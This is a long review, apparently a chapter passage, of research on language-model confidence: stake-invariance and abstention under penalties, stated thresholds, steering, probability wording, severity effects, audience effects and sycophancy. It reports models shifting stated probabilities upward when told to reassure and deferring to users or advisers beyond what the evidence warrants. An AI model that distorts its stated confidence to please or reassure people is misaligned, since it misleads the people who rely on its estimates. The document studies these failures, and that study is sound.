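The prospect of loss made some confidence judgments more accurate. When participants saw only the result of their own choice, they overestimated their chance of being correct by 14 points for gains and by less than 2 points for losses. A defender of stake-sensitive credences could credit caution with correcting their overconfidence, but the same caution would make a well-calibrated person underconfident. When participants also saw what the other symbol would have brought, they overestimated their accuracy by only 2.5 points for gains, so the extra feedback removed most of the error without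 any threat of loss.

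## Do models keep stakes out of their confidence and in their decisions?

If stake-invariance is right, a model should report the same confidence whatever the penalty for a wrong answer, but answer fewer questions as the penalty rises. Researchers can test both at once by telling a model the penalty, asking how confident it is and letting it decline to answer.

### What happens when the penalty rises

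Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* and called it RiskEval. In the prompt, they told the model that it would gain 1 point for a correct answer, lose L points for a wrong one and get 0 points for the word "ABSTAIN". They varied L from 0.1 to 100, which moves the decision threshold, L/(1 + L), from 9% to 99%. They changed nothing else in the prompt and never mentioned the threshold in it.

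They tested ten models: OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1-mini, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3n, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without extended reasoning, and a reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. The questions came from three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with very hard questions from many academic fields; GPQA Diamond, with graduate-level science questions; and GSM8K, with school maths problems.

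Neither the models' stated confidence nor how often they abstained changed much. They kept answering almost every question, even when one wrong answer cancelled out 100 right ones.

To compare scores across penalties, Wang and colleagues divided the average score by 1 + L. For a model that answers every question and is right a fraction a of the time, this gives

(a − (1 − a)L) / (1 + L) = a − L/(1 + L),

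which is its accuracy minus the threshold. A model that is right 40% of the time therefore scores −0.51 when L is 10, while a model that never answers scores 0. Wang and colleagues also worked out what each model would have scored if it had answered only when its stated confidence reached the threshold. These are the results for three models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 or more:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that matched the rule | Score with its own decisions | Score with the rule |
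|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |

The rule helped mainly by making the models answer less often. All ten still scored below zero with it, so each would have scored higher by never answering. GPT-5-nano gained the most because its confidence was rarely high enough to justify an answer. On GSM8K, where GPT-5-nano was usually right but its confidence was too low, the rule slightly lowered its score across all penalties, from 0.434 to 0.425.

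### Is steady confidence a failure?

In their abstract, Wang and colleagues criticise the models for not being "cost-aware" when they state their confidence and for not abstaining when penalties are high. But in an appendix, they call the steadiness of the confidence "a desirable property". The appendix is right, because a penalty is no evidence about whether an answer is correct. Only the failure to abstain is a mistake. If confidence also changed with the penalty, the rule in the last column of the table would count the penalty twice.

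A model that says 90% about everything will pass any test of stake-invariance, so passing doesn't by itself show that a model's confidence is informative. Two of the models illustrate the difference between confidence that never varies and confidence that tracks accuracy. The figures in brackets are calibration errors, the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Model | HLE | GPQA Diamond | GSM8K |
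|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% (83 points) | 92% (26 points) | nearly 100% (4 points) |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% (47 points) | 68% (9 points) | 81% (16 points) |

The reply is convincing for GPT-4.1-mini, whose confidence was almost as high on questions it nearly always got wrong as on questions it nearly always got right. It is less convincing for GPT-5-nano, whose confidence was badly calibrated on HLE but fell as the questions got harder. Its confidence could therefore change, but it didn't change with the penalty.

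Overconfidence also explains some of the answering, since a model that really is 91% confident should answer until the penalty reaches about 10. But it should not answer at a penalty of 100, and GPT-4.1-mini's decisions on HLE matched the rule only 15% of the time at penalties of 10 or more.

The prompt may partly explain this result. After the explanation of the scores came the instruction "provide your best answer", which sounds like an instruction to answer. Wang and colleagues tried a second version with an instruction to abstain if not confident enough, and almost nothing changed. This makes the prompt a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the second version still included the request for a best answer.

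Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, got a similar result with a different prompt, which allowed abstention and asked models to maximise their expected score. They tested 11 models on GSM8K, GPQA and medical exam questions, with penalties from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and gave wrong answers more than 10% of the time.

Mohamadi and colleagues blame training that rewards correct answers but scores wrong answers and "I don't know" the same, so a model loses nothing by guessing. When they put a penalty for wrong answers into the training reward instead of the prompt, small models did learn to abstain. On competition maths problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with no penalty gave wrong answers 11.4% of the time. With a penalty of 10, that fell to 2.75%, and the model abstained on 34% of the problems. But when they trained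 a single model to read the penalty from the prompt, it responded only weakly. It seems easier to teach a model one level of caution than to teach it to adjust its caution on request.

### Do models follow a threshold when someone states it?

A model in these tests had to turn the penalty into a threshold before it could use its confidence, and perhaps it went wrong at that step. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) removed the step by telling the model the threshold.

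They first had GPT-4o answer 1,000 factual questions, each with four options and no way to abstain. They calculated its confidence in each answer from its token probabilities, which they adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. Then they asked the same questions again with a fifth option, asking an all-knowing model for advice, and told GPT-4o to choose that option if it was less than T% confident. T ranged from 0 to 100.

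GPT-4o abstained more as T rose. Its earlier confidence and the stated threshold predicted its decisions about equally well. According to the model that the researchers fitted to these decisions, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when

T ≈ 1.80 × confidence − 97.6.

If GPT-4o had followed the instruction exactly, it would have abstained half the time when T equalled its confidence. At 80% confidence, the formula puts that threshold at 46%. So when GPT-4o was 80% sure and was told to answer if it was more than 60% sure, it would usually abstain. At 54% confidence, it would abstain about half the time even with a threshold of zero. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that it treats errors as worse than unnecessary abstentions. The fifth option may also have encouraged caution, because it offered free advice from a model that knows every answer, which is more useful than simply not answering.

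The researchers then changed confidence by altering the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B. They recorded this activity on 25 questions where the model was confident and 25 where it wasn't, and took the difference between the two averages. On new questions, they added this difference to the model's activity or subtracted it, a technique called activation steering. The model abstained 28% of the time without steering, 7% when the difference was added, and 66.5% when it was subtracted.

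This is good evidence that something inside the model controls whether it answers, but that may not be purely confidence. The researchers chose the 50 questions by measuring how far the probability of the best answer exceeded the probability of the abstention option. The difference they extracted could therefore include a general inclination to abstain as well as doubt about the answer.

Larger models also respond to a stated threshold. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions. The prompt stated a threshold of 50%, 75% or 90% and offered that fraction of a point for abstaining, which creates the same incentives as penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold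 rose.

Stating the rule improved scores. At a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models would have scored higher by never answering. They adjusted in the right direction but not far enough, whereas GPT-4o had been too cautious. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Is arithmetic the missing step?

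These results are only weak evidence that models can follow a threshold but can't derive one from a penalty, because the experiments used different models, questions and ways of abstaining. The exact wording of the prompt also had a large effect on Gemma 3. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, it abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that made it abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. Both prompts stated the threshold, so difficulty calculating it can't explain the difference.

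*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. Its main tests used 12 versions of four small open models, saved at different stages of training. With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained 20% of the time when the prompt stated the threshold and 24% of the time when it stated the equivalent penalty. Sparing these models the work of calculating the threshold from the penalty didn't make them more cautious.

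An instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" did make the models more cautious, raising abstention at the 75% threshold from 20% to 91%. But they still weren't following the threshold, because raising it from 50% to 90% changed their abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

That flat rate could be reasonable, since a model that thought it was less than 50% likely to be right on almost every question should abstain at all three thresholds. But this doesn't explain why, without the extra line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the models' abstention rate by 5.5 percentage points. On average, they declined to answer 13.5% of the questions at one threshold and then answered them at a higher one, which no fixed level of confidence could justify. Either the decisions were partly random or the threshold changed the models' confidence, and Moon can't rule out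 the second possibility.

Moon then made the task even easier by giving the model its own earlier answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the threshold. The model only had to compare two numbers and choose whether to give the answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Some of them may have trusted their own judgment over the probability they were given, which would be reasonable. When the prompt contained only the numbers and no question, the average rose to 0.18.

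Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, were better at comparing a probability with a threshold, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But they hardly compared their own confidence with the threshold when deciding whether to answer questions themselves. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about three points.

Splitting the task into steps may help. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) separates answering the question, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score, either as steps in one prompt or as a chain of prompts. According to Moon, frontier models made better choices with the steps separated. This suggests that capable models have the skills they need but don't reliably combine them unless prompted to.

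Software can also apply the threshold for the model, as Wang and colleagues did when they recalculated the scores. If a mushroom app sets its threshold at 99% and the model reports 80%, the app can show a warning instead of the answer. The model's confidence still has to be calibrated for the questions it is asked. When Moon corrected the models' confidence using one set of trivia questions and then applied a 75% threshold to another set, the result was worse than never answering.

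An app also needs information about the stakes. These experiments all expressed the stakes as points or percentages, but a walker is more likely to write, "My daughter is about to eat this." The model then has to estimate how bad a poisoning would be before it can set a confidence threshold, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge real users rarely specify. Words could work better than points because the model's training data presumably includes many warnings about children and wild mushrooms, but they could also distort the model's stated confidence when they should change only its advice.

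### Could stakes leak into the number?

Stakes are more likely to affect stated confidence if that confidence partly reflects how willing the model is to stand by its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) argues that it does. Models first answered a question and rated their confidence, without knowing that another decision would follow. They then saw their answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know".

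Kumaran measured how well a model's confidence predicted whether its answer was correct and whether it would later keep or withdraw that answer. In four models without extended reasoning, confidence ratings in words scored between 0.53 and 0.65 for predicting correctness, where guessing would score 0.5. The ratings usually predicted the later decision better, by a median of 0.13. For token probabilities, the median difference was only 0.02. In four reasoning models, stated confidence also predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness.

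The gap doesn't prove much by itself. If a perfectly calibrated model stood by every answer with a credence above 70%, its confidence would predict its decisions perfectly but its correctness only imperfectly, because some claims it gave 80% credence would be false. To address this problem, Kumaran removes the part of stated confidence that token probabilities can account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but it was barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

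Kumaran interprets the remainder as readiness to commit. It could also be mistaken belief, since a model that overestimates the chance that its answer is right will both report high confidence and keep its answer. Experiments on the models' internal activity support a close link between confidence and commitment, but they don't show which explanation is right. A model's activity right after it answered predicted whether it would later withdraw the answer. In Gemma 4, steering the activity along a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often the model withdrew its answers.

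If stated confidence reflects only what the model believes, even mistakenly, a child's arrival should not change it. But if it also partly reflects readiness to commit, the child's arrival could lower it by making the model more hesitant.

RiskEval doesn't rule out that a change in a model's willingness to answer could affect its stated confidence, because both stayed level up to a penalty of 100. In the threshold experiment, GPT-4o's willingness to answer did change, but Kumaran and colleagues had collected its stated confidence beforehand, in prompts that didn't mention a threshold.

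They measured GPT-4o's token probabilities again with the threshold in the prompt. The probability of the best answer then almost completely determined whether the model abstained, and knowing the threshold added little because the probability already reflected it. Some of this effect is unavoidable, because the probabilities of the four answers and the abstention option must add up to 100%. If the best answer has a probability of 80% without an abstention option, and abstention then takes 50% under a strict threshold, the best answer falls to 40% if all four answers shrink in proportion. It still has 80% of the probability that remains for real answers. Researchers can correct for this by leaving out the abstention option and rescaling the rest.

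No such correction exists for a number that the model states in words. To test whether stakes affect the stated number, researchers would need to take a model that abstains more as the stakes rise and ask for its confidence in the same answer at low and high stakes.

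## Should confidence be stated differently to different audiences?

Suppose a botanist and a tourist send a model the same photograph of a mushroom, and both times the model is 80% confident that it is edible. It might tell the botanist "80%, but check the stem for a ring", and tell the tourist "There's about a one in five chance that this isn't edible, so leave it alone". The wording, explanation and advice can reasonably depend on the audience, but both replies should convey the same probability because the evidence is the same.

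The botanist may still reach a different credence, since she can combine the model's answer with what she knows. If botanists ask only about specimens that puzzle them, her question may also be evidence about the mushroom, as a speaker's choice of words can be. Otherwise, her profession gives the model no information about it.

The model can also vary how precisely it states its confidence, because rounding does little harm. If its credence is 0.83 and it says "about 80%", a listener who adopts that figure increases her expected Brier penalty by only 0.03², or 0.0009. But if the model says "probably edible", meaning 80%, and the listener takes it to mean 60%, the misunderstanding adds 0.04.

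### Why "unlikely" means different percentages

Definitions of probability words differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses "unlikely" for probabilities below 33%. On the scale that Kumaran and colleagues gave to language models, "unlikely" meant 30 to 40%, and a 15% chance was "really unlikely". Readers also interpret these words differently. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) asked people in Britain what percentage "unlikely" conveyed. The average answer was 19% in one experiment and 24% in another, with standard deviations of 13 and 17 points.

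Medical terms cause similar problems. According to Vanderbilt Health's *AI gets risk wrong in the clinic* (2026), the European Commission recommends calling a side effect "rare" if it affects up to 1 in 1,000 people and "common" if it affects up to 1 in 10. Medical Economics' *5 ways to help patients understand risk* (2025) advises doctors to replace "rare" with a number such as "2 in 100", which is common by the Commission's definition.

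Part of the variation comes from what people compare a probability with. Juanchich and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people more often called a 30% chance "unlikely" if someone had just estimated 50%, and "a chance" if someone had just estimated 10%. The comparison can also depend on a listener's expertise. A botanist who knows that nearly every mushroom with this cap is edible might call an 80% chance doubtful, while a tourist who assumes that most wild mushrooms are poisonous might call it promising.

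Numbers avoid much, but not all, of this confusion. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, note that people who are less comfortable with numbers often misinterpret them, and that even doctors struggle with statistical risk. A model can give both a number and a phrase, so that the number makes clear what the phrase means.

### "Unlikely" or "a small chance"?

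Two phrases can convey about the same probability and still make people think about different things. Juanchich and colleagues asked 481 people to complete a sentence about a flood. Some read "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because…", and others read that there was "a small possibility" of a flood. They could choose a reason against a flood (the area is far from the river) or a reason for one (it is close). With "unlikely", 97% chose the reason against, compared with 20% for "a small possibility". On average, people took "unlikely" to mean a 24% chance and "a small possibility" to mean 19%, so a lower perceived probability doesn't explain the difference in their choices.

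The choice of phrase also affected how much people thought scientists agreed. In another experiment, 802 people read one of four versions of an IPCC projection about global warming.

| Wording of the projection | Scientists thought to agree, out of 100 | People who focused on 3 °C happening |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" to reach 3 °C | 42 | 34% |
| "A small probability" of reaching 3 °C | 59 | 75% |
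| "A 10–33% probability" of reaching 3 °C | 62 | 79% |
| "Likely" not to reach 3 °C | 40 | 39% |

Inferring disagreement from "unlikely" can be reasonable when an individual is speaking, because people often use the word to reject someone else's higher estimate. The inference makes less sense for IPCC statements, since the IPCC's guidelines prescribe "unlikely" for low probabilities. The effect was no smaller among people who knew of the IPCC, although they may not have known its guidelines.

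Juanchich and colleagues recommend phrases such as "a small probability" for risks that people should prepare for. They cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was "unlikely" than when it had "a small probability". The evidence about concern is less consistent. The four wordings in the table caused about equal concern, but in the next experiment "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely".

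Describing the mushroom as "unlikely to be poisonous" may encourage the tourist to eat it, while "a 20% chance of being poisonous" may draw his attention to the danger. The second phrase seems better when eating the mushroom requires 99% confidence that it is safe, and it doesn't misstate the probability.

### When the outcome is worse

The psychologists Adam Harris and Adam Corner found that people read a phrase such as "unlikely" as a higher probability when the outcome is worse, which is called the severity effect. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (Liefgreen, Jenkins and Osman, 2024) describes an experiment about an "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" rise in sea level. People gave the phrase a higher percentage when the rise would make an island disappear than when high cliffs protected the island. Other studies have found the same effect with percentages and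 ratios, so giving a number doesn't fully prevent it.

A speaker who knew about the effect could choose a weaker phrase for a severe outcome, so that the listener ended up with the right probability. Weather forecasters seem to choose a stronger one instead. Liefgreen and colleagues ran two studies with 363 participants from weather services and a meteorological college in Southeast Asia. Each participant read about the possible impact of a weather event, along with a range of probabilities such as 10–30%, and placed a warning on a grid. The grid had four levels of likelihood, from "very low" to "high", and four levels of severity, so forecasters could show that an impact was severe without exaggerating its likelihood.

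In the main study of 213 participants, forecasters on average still chose higher likelihood rows for severe impacts than for minor ones, even when the stated probabilities were the same.

| Country | Participants whose likelihood ratings were higher overall for severe impacts | Statistically significant effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 79% | Yes |
| Indonesia | 61% | Yes |
| Malaysia | 52% | No |
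| Philippines | 47% | No |

Liefgreen and colleagues suggest that the effect may have been missing in Malaysia and the Philippines because participants there weren't answering in their first language. But their 150-person pilot study found the effect in the Philippines, where participants also answered in English, and not in Indonesia. The effect may also have been missing from the main study in the Philippines because the recruitment email there mistakenly included the research questions. The differences between countries are therefore hard to interpret. In every country and both studies, though, forecasters gave higher likelihoods to impacts they themselves rated as more severe.

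Most of the exaggeration doesn't seem to have been deliberate. When the researchers asked forecasters whether they would raise the likelihood for a severe impact, only 17 to 32% in each country said they would, and their answers didn't predict what they had done. Some forecasters may have been comparing each probability with how often such events normally happen. Severe impacts are rarer, so a 40% chance of one is more remarkable.

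### Does exaggeration protect people?

One defence of exaggeration is that underestimating a disaster usually does more harm than overestimating it. Suppose a forecaster thinks the right probability of a flood is equally likely to be 10%, 20% or 30%. Each percentage point too low causes 3 units of harm, and each point too high causes 1. Forecasting 20% causes an average harm of (10 + 0 + 30)/3, or 13.3. Forecasting 30% causes (20 + 10 + 0)/3, or 10, so the higher forecast is better.

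This defence depends on the forecaster being unsure of the probability. If she knew it was 20%, saying 30% would only make her forecast worse. Liefgreen and colleagues accept this and conclude that forecasters have more reason to adjust a forecast when they are less sure of it. But even when the forecaster is unsure, the overall chance of a flood is 20%, the average of the three possibilities, and a resident needs that figure to make her own decision.

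Suppose the resident would lose 30 points by moving her belongings upstairs. A shallow flood would do 50 points of damage, so her threshold for moving them is a 30/50, or 60%, chance of flooding. For a deep flood that would do 100 points of damage, her threshold falls to 30%, which already accounts for the greater severity.

If the forecaster reports the true risk of a deep flood, 20%, the resident leaves her belongings where they are and loses 20 points on average. If the forecaster says 50% because the flood would be deep, she moves them and loses 30. She is 10 points worse off because the severity of the flood was counted twice, once in the forecast and once in her threshold.

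Changing a forecast from 20% to 50% multiplies the odds by four. If the forecaster did this in every deep-flood forecast, the resident would move her belongings whenever the true risk was above about 10%, as if a deep flood did 310 points of damage instead of 100. If a deep flood actually did 200 points of damage, her threshold would be 15% and an honest forecast of 20% would be enough to make her act, so exaggerating wouldn't help then either.

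Exaggerating a risk can help someone who doesn't adjust for its severity. Suppose her neighbour never acts on a risk below 40%. Facing a 20% risk of losing 200 points, he does nothing and loses 40 on average. A forecast of 50% would make him move his belongings, and he would lose only 30. But the forecaster could instead tell him how deep the flood would be, which is what the severity column on the grid is for. And if he noticed that only one in five of the floods forecast at 50% arrived, he would learn to read "50%" as 20% and ignore a real 50% risk.

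Public warnings reach both kinds of listener. Liefgreen and colleagues say that perfectly calibrated forecasts would be best, because people could then apply their own thresholds, but they doubt that forecasters can achieve this. Their study also suggests that speakers' and listeners' exaggerations can add up. When the same forecasters translated warnings back into percentages, they gave higher figures for severe impacts than for minor ones in the same likelihood row. A disaster's severity could therefore raise the forecaster's warning, raise the listener's reading of it and lower the listener's threshold for acting.

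### How models put probabilities into words

Models and their readers may also attach different probabilities to the same words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to give a percentage for each of 11 words and phrases, then compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the phrases in the same order as people did but gave higher percentages to most of them, including "unlikely" and "likely". The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people, though some people put it near zero and others near 50%.

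Petridis and colleagues conclude that when a model calls a side effect "unlikely", a patient will tend to infer a lower probability than the model is expressing. This conclusion assumes that models choose words the same way they interpret them. To check, the researchers gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked separately what number the phrase meant. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original numbers by 4.5 points on average. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, the average difference was 27 points, slightly worse than the 25 points it would have scored by answering 50 every time.

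Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested the choice of words directly and found errors in the other direction. They gave nine models sets of simulated risk estimates and asked them to choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Compared with the percentages that experts assign to these phrases, GPT-5.4's choices were off by 8 points on average, with almost no bias toward overstating or understating the probability. Most of the others were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to choose phrases that overstated it. These were mostly small models, and experts may understand the phrases differently from the public, so the two studies don't establish which way a model's words will generally mislead readers.

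The models described the risks in six situations, including floods, cancer, gambling and sightings of the northern lights. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues report no systematic effect of the stakes, but their score measures whether a model gives stronger phrases to higher probabilities within one situation. A model that described every flood risk one step too strongly could lose less than a tenth of the score, for never using the weakest phrase. The score therefore might not reveal a severity effect like the forecasters'. The evidence against such an effect is better for GPT-5.4, which chose the same phrase for a given probability very consistently and changed little between situations.

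Nicholas Jackson and Jessica Ancker of Vanderbilt Health studied how models explain medical risks to patients. They gave four commercial models 800 questions written as if by patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI misrepresents medical risk terms*. When the models gave a number for "rare", it was as high as 4% on average, 40 times the European Commission's limit for the term. When the patient sounded anxious or the situation was severe, the models were more likely to avoid giving a number, and their answers were longer and more readable. More readable explanations are a sensible response to anxiety, but an anxious patient who hears "rare" without a number may imagine a much larger risk than the doctor meant.

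Stuff, a South African technology site, reports that models often gave different percentages for probability words when the prompt was in Chinese instead of English. That would be appropriate if Chinese readers understand the corresponding words differently, because the model would need different words to convey the same probability to both audiences.

### Do models change the number for different listeners?

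There is little controlled evidence about whether a model states a different probability when only the listener changes. The most direct test is an informal one of GPT-4o, described in a blog post. The author asked for the probability that researchers would solve AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) before 2040. Each prompt described the audience as either a researcher or a policy-maker, and half the versions included an instruction to reassure that person. The author ran each version eight times in separate conversations.

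Changing the audience from a researcher to a policy-maker made little difference, but telling the model to reassure either one raised its stated probability by nearly 30 points. A listener's need for reassurance doesn't make alignment easier to solve, so the increase was unwarranted. However, the test used only one question, which has no known answer, and one old model. An instruction to reassure someone is also different from a description of who is listening. The result justifies a proper experiment, but it doesn't show how much models usually shift their stated confidence.

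Researchers have done more work on personas, the characters that a prompt tells a model to play. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on science questions of varying difficulty. They had the models answer ten questions at a time and, in a separate prompt, estimate how many they would get right. They report that the models were more confident when playing an expert and less confident when playing a layman, although their accuracy hardly changed.

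The models answered the questions under the instruction "You are a" followed by the role, but the prompt about confidence described another person, A, as an expert or a layman and asked how many questions A could answer. It is sensible to expect an expert to do better than a layman. Comparing the estimate for A with the model's own accuracy doesn't show that the model's confidence in itself was wrong.

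Xu and colleagues' experiment with demographic personas is more informative, because both prompts told the model that it was a person of a certain race, gender and age. Llama-3 and Claude 3 underestimated their scores with every kind of persona, and more so when the persona was a woman than when it was a man. Their accuracy again hardly changed. GPT-4o's estimates were much more even.

A model playing a character might give a low estimate because it is predicting how well such a person would do. That estimate could be accurate for the person but would still mislead someone relying on the answers, which come from the model. If an app tells a model to play a friendly forest ranger, the model's stated confidence about a mushroom should change only if playing the ranger makes its answers more or less accurate.

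How users describe a problem can affect accuracy. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that 12 models answered 63.5% of medical questions correctly when a case was written in a clinician's voice, but 54.6% and 53.1% when the same facts were written in two patient voices. Technical vocabulary alone may not explain the drop. In *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), models' conclusions about medical treatments agreed with each other 76.1% of the time for technical questions and 75.5% for plain-language ones, although agreement isn't the same as accuracy.

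If a model identifies mushrooms less accurately when a tourist describes "a little bag at the bottom" than when a botanist describes "a volva", it should be less confident in its answer to the tourist. *Same Illness, Different Voice* measured accuracy but not stated confidence, so it doesn't show whether models make that adjustment.

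## How far should a user's opinion move a model's confidence?

Suppose a model tells a user that a mushroom they have found is 80% likely to be edible, and the user replies, "I think it's poisonous." The reply is evidence from someone who has seen the mushroom. Philosophers call such evidence testimony, and it can justify a lower figure. Sycophancy is moving towards a user's view by more than that evidence justifies, so to recognise it we need some idea of how strong the evidence is.

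### What is an opinion worth?

Suppose the walker is right about 60% of poisonous mushrooms and 60% of edible ones. He says "poisonous" about 60% of the poisonous ones and 40% of the edible ones. By Bayes' rule, his opinion multiplies the odds that this one is edible by 40/60. The odds fall from 4:1 to about 2.7:1, so the model's confidence that it is edible should fall from 80% to about 73%. The table gives the results for other walkers.

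| How often the walker is right | Confidence in "edible" after he says "poisonous" | Confidence after he says "edible" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 73% | 86% |
| 80% | 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 31% | 97% |

If there are only two possible answers and the model is 80% confident in its own, it should switch to the walker's answer only if he is right more than 80% of the time.

His overall accuracy doesn't always show how much his opinion should count. In a wood where 60% of the mushrooms are poisonous, a walker who calls every mushroom poisonous is right 60% of the time, but his opinion is worthless because he would have said the same about any mushroom. The calculation also assumes that he isn't relying on evidence the model has already used, such as something visible in the photograph.

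A model rarely knows how reliable a user is, so it has to estimate. If half of walkers are right 90% of the time and the other half are guessing, a random walker is right 70% of the time, and his saying "poisonous" should lower the model's confidence to 63%. If the walker says he is a mycologist, and 80% of people who say so are right 90% of the time while the rest are guessing, his expected accuracy rises to 82%, and the model's confidence should fall to 47%. The model needs some idea of how often such claims are true, but it doesn't need proof of this one.

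If the walker repeats his opinion without giving new grounds, the model's confidence shouldn't change, because he would probably repeat it whether or not the mushroom was poisonous. A model that treated each repetition as a new opinion from someone who is right 60% of the time would go from 80% to 73%, 64%, 54% and then 44%, so he could change its answer by saying the same thing four times. Those figures would be correct if four equally reliable walkers had examined the mushroom independently. If he instead points out a sac at the base of the stem, the model should lower its confidence because of the sac, but not a second time for an opinion based on the same sac.

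### Do models give disagreement too much weight?

To compare a model with this standard, researchers have to tell it how reliable the other opinion is. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, did this with questions about the latitudes of cities. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two options. The researchers then told it that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had chosen the same option or the other one. They invented this other model, so they could pair any advice with any accuracy. They calculated Gemma's confidence from its token probabilities, which they first adjusted to match its accuracy.

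In some trials, Gemma couldn't see its first answer when it was asked again. Opposing advice then changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule required, while supporting advice changed it 1.1 times as much. If a model overreacted to opposing advice by 2.58 times, a walker who is right 60% of the time would lower its confidence about the mushroom to 61% instead of 73%.

Trials in which Bayes' rule requires only a tiny change can inflate a ratio like this. But the researchers also measured how confident Gemma initially had to be to keep its answer at least half the time, and the excess is just as clear in that measure.

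| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence needed under Bayes' rule | Confidence Gemma needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

When a question has two possible answers, an adviser who is right half the time is no better than guessing. Yet Gemma usually switched to such an adviser's answer when its confidence in its own answer was below 77%.

Seeing its own first answer had the opposite effect on Gemma. It raised Gemma's confidence by about 21 points even without any advice, although that answer was not new evidence. When advice opposed its first answer, Gemma changed the answer 85% of the time if it was hidden but only 39% of the time if it was visible. Its final confidence in its first answer was on average 30 points too low when that answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible. A model can normally see what it said earlier in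 a conversation, so its stubbornness may hide how much weight it gives to disagreement. After correcting for the effect of seeing the answer, Kumaran and colleagues still found that opposing advice had twice the weight it should have.

Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also showed both tendencies. The adviser was supposedly another model, so deference to the user can't explain why its disagreement had such a large effect.

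### Does an opinion count for more because it is the user's?

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate deference to the user from the influence of opinions in general. They asked models for probabilities under three conditions. In the mushroom case, the question in the abstract condition would be how likely the mushroom is to be poisonous given some evidence. The third-party condition would add "Emma believes it is poisonous", and the user condition would change this to "I believe it is poisonous".

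BASIL's descriptive measure is the change in log-odds from one condition to another. The extra effect of the user is

logit P(user condition) − logit P(third-party condition).

Atwell and colleagues applied it to forecasts of how conversations would end, moral judgments, and judgments of what is acceptable in different cultures. The last column of the table below shows how the extra effect alone would change a confidence of 80% if the user said "poisonous".

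| Model | Effect of a third party's belief | Extra effect when the belief is the user's | 80% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 74% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 77% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 79% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 79% |

The extra effect was statistically significant for all six models but small for the two commercial ones. It measures sycophancy only if the user and the third party are equally good sources. That assumption is reasonable in these tests because nothing in the prompts suggested that the user knew more. It would be less reasonable if the walker were holding the mushroom and Emma had only heard about it.

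The comparison also takes the third party's effect as the standard, and that effect could be too large or too small. We can check by calculating how often a user would have to be right to justify the whole change from the abstract condition, which is 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 60% for GPT-4o mini and 76% for Llama 3.2 1B. Treating a stranger as right 60% of the time doesn't seem foolish, so GPT-4o mini's total change may have been about right.

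In one attempt to reduce sycophancy, Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B to give the same well-reasoned probabilities in all three conditions. The extra effect of the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the effect of a third party rose from about zero to 0.66. The trained model treated users and third parties more alike partly because it had started deferring to third parties.

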